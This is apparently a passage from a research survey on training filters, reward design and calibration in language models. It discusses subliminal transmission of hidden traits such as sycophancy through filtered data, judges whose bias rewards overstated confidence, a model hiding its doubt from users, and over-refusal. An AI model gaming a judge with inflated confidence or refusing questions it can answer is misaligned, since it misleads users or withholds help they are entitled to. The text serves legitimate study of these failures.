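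How much of the preference reaches the model also depends on how the developer trains it. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of selection to pass on a preference for owls. On one dataset, the student barely acquired this unwanted preference when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, and acquired it more strongly when the penalty was higher, even though developers often use such penalties to keep training from changing a model too much.

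### Filtering a model's own output

Subliminal learning is strongest when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a starting point, as they usually do in self-training. Not every round adds a hidden trait, because training on exact samples has no average effect when the two models are identical, as the earlier derivation showed. The risk arises when they differ, for example when a developer tunes a model, has it generate data and then trains a fresh copy of the original on that data. Any trait the tuned model picked up could pass to the new copy along with the intended skill.

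A content filter can remove false statements and open flattery from such data, but it may not remove the trait behind them. If a tuned model has become sycophantic, deleting its sycophantic answers might leave a trace of the trait in the rest. Cloud and colleagues' results with badly behaved teacher models make this plausible, although the paraphrase experiments tested only animal preferences. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

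Hu and colleagues propose examining a dataset by searching for the written instruction that would make a model most likely to produce it. On number lists from teacher models that favored one of four animals, 18 of 20 searches recovered an instruction that named the right animal. The method sometimes found the trait in data that had not changed the student model, and the student could acquire the trait from that data under different training settings. A dataset that proves harmless in one training run may therefore still pass on a trait in another.

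## Can a filter be built that favours honesty?

Removing dishonest text one trait at a time would be slow, and no developer could be sure of having found every trait. The alternative is to change the filter's score so that a writer gets the best expected score by stating exactly how confident they are. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, and forecasters have had one since 1950, when Glenn Brier published his in a weather journal.

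### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

Suppose an answerer is right with probability *p* and reports a confidence of *q*. The Brier penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The answerer therefore does best by reporting *p*.

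Now suppose a judge likes a confident tone and adds a bonus of *b* × *q*. The expected score becomes:

*b* × *q* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

Raising *q* slightly adds *b* per unit to the expected score and subtracts 2(*q* − *p*) per unit. The expected score is highest at *q* = *p* + *b*/2, or at *q* = 1 if that sum exceeds 1. A bonus of 0.2 therefore rewards an overstatement of 10 percentage points. The table shows the scores for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

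| Reported confidence | Expected penalty | Bonus at *b* = 0.2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The penalty is almost flat near the honest report. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to it, so even a small bonus for confidence can outweigh it. Developers often add several scores together, and a biased judge behind any one of them can introduce such a bonus. The corrected reward models described earlier try to remove that bias from the judge itself.

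A filter with a cut-off can favour exaggerated confidence, because the Brier score rewards honesty only on average. Suppose a filter keeps answers with a penalty below 0.05. An honest report of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so the filter never keeps it. A report of 100% gets no penalty when the answer is right, so the filter keeps it 70% of the time. Keeping each answer with a probability of 1 minus its penalty would restore the incentive to be honest. The filter would then keep the honest report 79% of the time and the exaggerated one 70% of the time.

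### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

If the Brier penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by adding one point for a right answer. A model that gives an answer with probability *p* of being right, and reports that probability honestly, then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

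Some other proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. Under that rule, an honest 50% answer earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward as Damani and colleagues by averaging over users who tolerate different levels of risk.

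Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
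| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The honest reward lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on the training task and did not lower it on the others. The model trained for correctness alone had an ECE equal to its error rate, which means its stated confidence was near 100% for almost every answer. The model trained with the Brier term still had an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, so its calibration only partly transferred to them.

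### What can stand in for a known answer

The Brier penalty depends on whether the answer was right, so calculating it requires knowing that. If a judge's verdict replaces the known answer, a model scores best by reporting the chance that the judge will approve. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model then scores best by claiming 66% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and 42% in one with a 20% chance. The overstatement is largest for the answers least likely to be right. Adding more judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

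Open-ended text is harder still. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when many different answers are valid, there is no single target whose probability a developer could measure, and that reducing a long answer to "correct" or "incorrect" loses much of its meaning. Developers have several partial substitutes:

- They can check individual claims against a reference text, though this misses whatever the reference does not cover.
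- They can compare the answer with a human-written original, which may itself contain errors.
- They can wait for a result, such as whether an agent finishes its task, but this says little about any single statement.
- They can measure how often the model's own samples agree, which cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time.

*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses task results to correct a model's biased ratings of its own actions. The models played text games, such as finding ingredients in a house and cooking a meal, and rated each of their actions as useful or not. "Inventory" commands, which only list what the player is carrying, were rated useful 81% of the time. After training on such ratings, the model used 24% of its actions to check its inventory.

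To correct this, the researchers also rewarded the model for rating its actions in line with the share of the available points it had won. Across three games, Llama 3 8B's average success rate on unseen tasks was 22.3% when the games' own points were the only reward. Adding the biased self-ratings raised it to 27.4%, and correcting them raised it to 30.5%. The method requires a score from the environment, which most conversations don't provide.

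### Separate judges for quality, factuality and safety

In the Meta report *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use language models as judges during pretraining. In their main experiments, a model with 1.4 billion parameters reads part of a web document and writes 16 continuations of 128 tokens each. A stronger model that has already been post-trained judges them, and training then makes the best continuation more probable and the worst less probable. In the safety experiments, a stronger model can also rewrite the document's original continuation to provide a safe example, although the best safety result came without rewriting.

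The judge has a separate prompt for each goal. For quality, it picks the more coherent of two continuations or, if both are coherent, the one that is more factual and otherwise better. For factuality, it compares a continuation with the human-written original and labels it as containing no, possible or definite false claims. For safety, it decides whether the text is safe. The factuality and safety runs also include the quality score.

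| Training | Quality (share of comparisons won against original model) | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 42.3 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary pretraining, general text | 49.0% | 44.0 | 76.9 |
| Quality judge, general text | 86.3% | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Factuality and quality judges, general text | 84.0% | 57.6 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary pretraining, text chosen as unsafe | 54.5% | 40.8 | 75.5 |
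| Safety and quality judges, text chosen as unsafe | 73.6% | 38.0 | 91.1 |

The quality judge left factuality almost unchanged, even though its prompt mentioned factual accuracy. The safety judge lowered factuality by 2.8 points compared with ordinary training on the same text. The factuality run improved safety about as much as the quality run did, so the safety gain probably came from the quality score that both runs used. A developer who wants factual text evidently has to score factuality directly.

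Tan and colleagues report that factuality rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, the gain is 31%. GPT-OSS-120B both judged the continuations in training and graded every factuality test except TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores also rose, from 21.5% to 27.7% in one format and from 35.5% to 42.5% in another, so the improvement is not only a closer match to the grader's preferences. But the gain was much larger on unseen web text graded by GPT-OSS-120B, where the score rose from 35.4 to 63.5.

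The factuality average is also an odd measure of knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 26.3 on it, well below the original small model, even though it scored 66.4% on MMLU and the small model scored 26.4%.

Judges also disagree about what is false. The researchers asked three models to look for false claims in 200 passages of the original web text, without a reference. With the same prompt, GPT-OSS-120B found definite errors in 21% of the passages, GPT-4o in 2% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in none. Supplying the human-written text as a reference made the judges better at assessing model-written continuations, but this assumes the human text is accurate.

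When Llama 3.1 8B judged which passages were original and which had been deliberately spoiled, it was right 45 to 56% of the time, depending on the source, which is about chance. It favoured passages that felt complete over those that fitted the context, despite instructions to ignore incompleteness. Training it on pairs of original and spoiled passages raised its accuracy above 90%. This fix resembles the counterfactual examples described earlier.

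The pretraining experiments did not measure calibration. The factuality prompt gives half marks to "uncertain content that may be inaccurate", so a hedged guess could score lower than a vague sentence that makes no claim.

### Using wrong answers without teaching them

A filter that keeps only right answers also removes the examples from which a model could learn to recognise its mistakes. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mistakes and uses them to train the model to judge whether its own answers are correct. The model tries each mathematics problem several times, and its attempts are checked against an answer key. Only the correct solutions become examples of how to solve the problem, but every attempt becomes an example of self-assessment, in which the model sees the solution and must say "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct.

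The researchers repeated this for three rounds and compared it with STaR, a standard method that trains only on correct solutions. The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with STaR's result first in each cell and EPICAR's second.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.5% → 3.3% | 0.491 → 0.573 | 0.838 → 0.871 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 7.4% → 8.6% | 0.562 → 0.568 | 0.382 → 0.108 |
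| Llama 3, 8B | 13.5% → 14.4% | 0.570 → 0.595 | 0.494 → 0.415 |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B | 38.2% → 42.3% | 0.430 → 0.637 | 0.124 → 0.297 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 43.2% → 43.5% | 0.765 → 0.835 | 0.273 → 0.137 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 49.5% → 49.8% | 0.710 → 0.797 | 0.179 → 0.131 |

Discrimination improved in all six models, and accuracy fell only in the smallest model, by less than 0.2 points. ECE improved in four models and got worse in the smallest of each family. EPICAR also trains on more examples than STaR, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the "no" labels.

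Calibration did not always carry over to easier problems. The largest Qwen model trained with EPICAR answered 89.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics questions correctly, but its ECE was 0.364, compared with 0.215 for STaR. Because only 10.5% of its answers were wrong, overconfidence can explain at most 0.105 of that calibration error, so the model must have given low confidence to many right answers. It was trained on problems it got wrong about half the time, and may have learned to give low confidence as a result. Yeom and colleagues note that they have tested the method only where a program can check the answer.

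Tan and colleagues also use both right and wrong attempts, but with the Brier score. Their model, Qwen3 4B, solves a mathematics problem, then writes a critique of its solution and ends with a confidence number. They reward the solution for correctness and, separately, the critique for calibration. Compared with training for correctness alone, average AUROC on five benchmarks rose from 0.61 to 0.84, ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.107, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.1%.

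The model's answers did not become more honest in the same way. In one test question, nine trees had died in a storm, and the model was asked how many more had died than survived, without being given the total. It answered 9. In its critique, it then noted the missing information and put the chance of being right at 10%, but a user who saw only the answer would get no warning.

### Matching stated confidence to the model's own doubt

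*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RLMF, designed for a different kind of honesty, in which a model's stated confidence matches its consistency across repeated answers. If 80% of a model's samples support a sentence, the faithful confidence is about 80%, whether or not the sentence is true.

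The model gives a confidence score for every sentence it writes. It earns rewards for faithful scores, correct answers, agreement between confidence and truth, and the right format. The model also predicts what share of its scores will turn out to be faithful, and the accuracy of that prediction is:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer's scores are more faithful than average, the training program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. For example, if the model predicts 80% and the actual share is 50%, *Z* is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. If it predicts 90% and the actual share is 10%, the multiplier is only 1.36. Among these answers, training therefore favours those the model assessed most accurately.

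The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The Brier penalty compares the model's consistency with the truth, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Without self-prediction | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
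| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Without self-prediction | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure is for Qwen, whose accuracy fell by two points with self-prediction. For Llama, the improvement was 9%, and the Brier penalty was higher than without self-prediction. Llama's stated confidence reflected its own uncertainty more faithfully but was a less reliable guide to whether its answers were correct. A model that gives the same false answer every time can get a perfect faithfulness score if it reports complete certainty.

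RLMF also filters its training questions. Before training, the model answers each candidate question, hedging if it is unsure, and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest, so the filter does not just favour answers the model rates highly. On Qwen, training on this selection gave a faithfulness of 0.83 and an accuracy of 57%, compared with 0.76 and 23% for a random selection. Training on the random selection cut accuracy to less than half its starting level, a surprising result, so the comparison needs repeating. On Llama, random selection gave the same accuracy and a slightly better Brier penalty.

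A separate model turns the scores into ordinary language by rewriting the answer with suitable hedges. Faithfulness stayed about the same after rewriting, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The trained model learns to produce numbers, so the hedges disappear if a developer skips the rewriting step.

### Keeping "I don't know"

A filter that keeps only correct answers encourages guessing, because it discards every "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks create the same incentive by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a right answer instead earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With no penalty a model should always guess, and with a penalty of 3 it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

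Keeping some abstentions in the training set may matter more than how much weight they get. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5% of training examples that seemed to most influence whether a model abstains. They tried deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers with varied forms of "I don't know". In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deletion and extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Replacing the answers increased abstention on unanswerable questions, and by more than replacing randomly chosen answers did.

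A filter can delete or repeat text but cannot rewrite it, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a model cautious by filtering alone. But many filters remove far more than 2.5% of their pool, and larger deletions could have larger effects.

Teaching a model to abstain can also make it refuse questions it could answer. Developers commonly test what a model knows, then train it to refuse the questions it gets wrong. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that the resulting model may be too cautious or may still invent answers. The difficulty is with questions the model gets right only some of the time. If it gets a question right four times in ten, refusing withholds a useful guess, while answering plainly hides a 60% chance of error. Giving the answer with a stated confidence of 40% avoids both problems. Refusal labels also go out of date as a model learns more, so a developer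 who reuses them may teach a newer model to refuse questions it can answer.

The evidence on refusals is mixed:

- *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that two training methods raised refusal rates on a test of image questions to 84–95%. The study found no increase in false refusals on a set of ordinary questions, but some responses combined a refusal with an answer.
- In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.
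- *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that order matters. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests and then unknown questions substantially reduced its general ability and correct answers, whereas the reverse order preserved both.

Later training can also make a model less cautious about answering. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark in which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24%. A developer therefore needs to count refusals on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and repeat the count after every later stage of training.

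### An audit a developer could run

A developer can test an existing filter by changing one trait while holding the content fixed. To test hedging, the developer makes two versions of each of 1,000 texts, one with an expression of doubt and one without, and runs both through the whole filter, including its cut-off. Only pairs with different outcomes matter. If the filter keeps only the plain version in 70 pairs and only the hedged version in 30, hedging lowers the keep rate by four percentage points. If hedging had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 audits.

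The developer should do this separately for right and wrong answers. These invented keep rates show why.

| Filter | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises all doubt | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Favours doubt on wrong answers | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

A test that used only right answers would not distinguish these filters. Even the full test covers only traits someone thought to check, so it would miss hidden signals such as slightly unusual number frequencies. It can also miss indirect effects. If hedged texts tend to discuss difficult subjects and the filter gives such subjects lower scores, hedges will disappear even though adding a hedge to a text doesn't change its score. Counting hedges in the texts the filter kept and dropped would reveal that loss, but not its cause.

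Next, the developer can check random claims from the kept and dropped text against outside sources to see which text is more accurate. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy takes roughly 900 claims from each set. The developer should compare claims within the same topic, since some topics are easier to get right. This check measures truth rather than honesty, and it cannot assess predictions, opinions or claims that no source covers. If a model does the checking, its errors also affect the result.

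To learn whether the filter changes a model, the developer has to train one copy on the kept text and another, as a control, on a random subset of equal size. The developer could follow Luo and colleagues, who started every run from the same model, kept the training settings and data order fixed, and compared their chosen examples with several random sets. A further control set, matched to the filtered text in topic, format and length, would help separate the effects of those features from the effects of the filter's other preferences. The experiment measures the combined effect of everything the filter favours, so it cannot isolate the trait responsible. Results from a small model may also not hold for a large one, and results from one round may not hold after ten.

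Finally, the developer should measure calibration before and after training, in both the filtered model and the control, using more than one metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE depends on how the developer groups the confidence scores. The Brier penalty can fall simply because accuracy rises, since the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the formula above shrinks as *p* rises past 50%. Reporting both metrics alongside accuracy and AUROC makes it easier to see what changed. A fall in AUROC is the more serious warning, because rescaling does little to repair it.

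The test should include questions unlike those in the training data, and should record the model's wording and refusals as well as its probabilities. It should also come after post-training, which can change or reverse effects from earlier stages. These measures cannot show whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong, so sycophancy needs its own test, with prompts that suggest a false answer. They also average over many answers, so they can miss harmful actions that a model takes very rarely.
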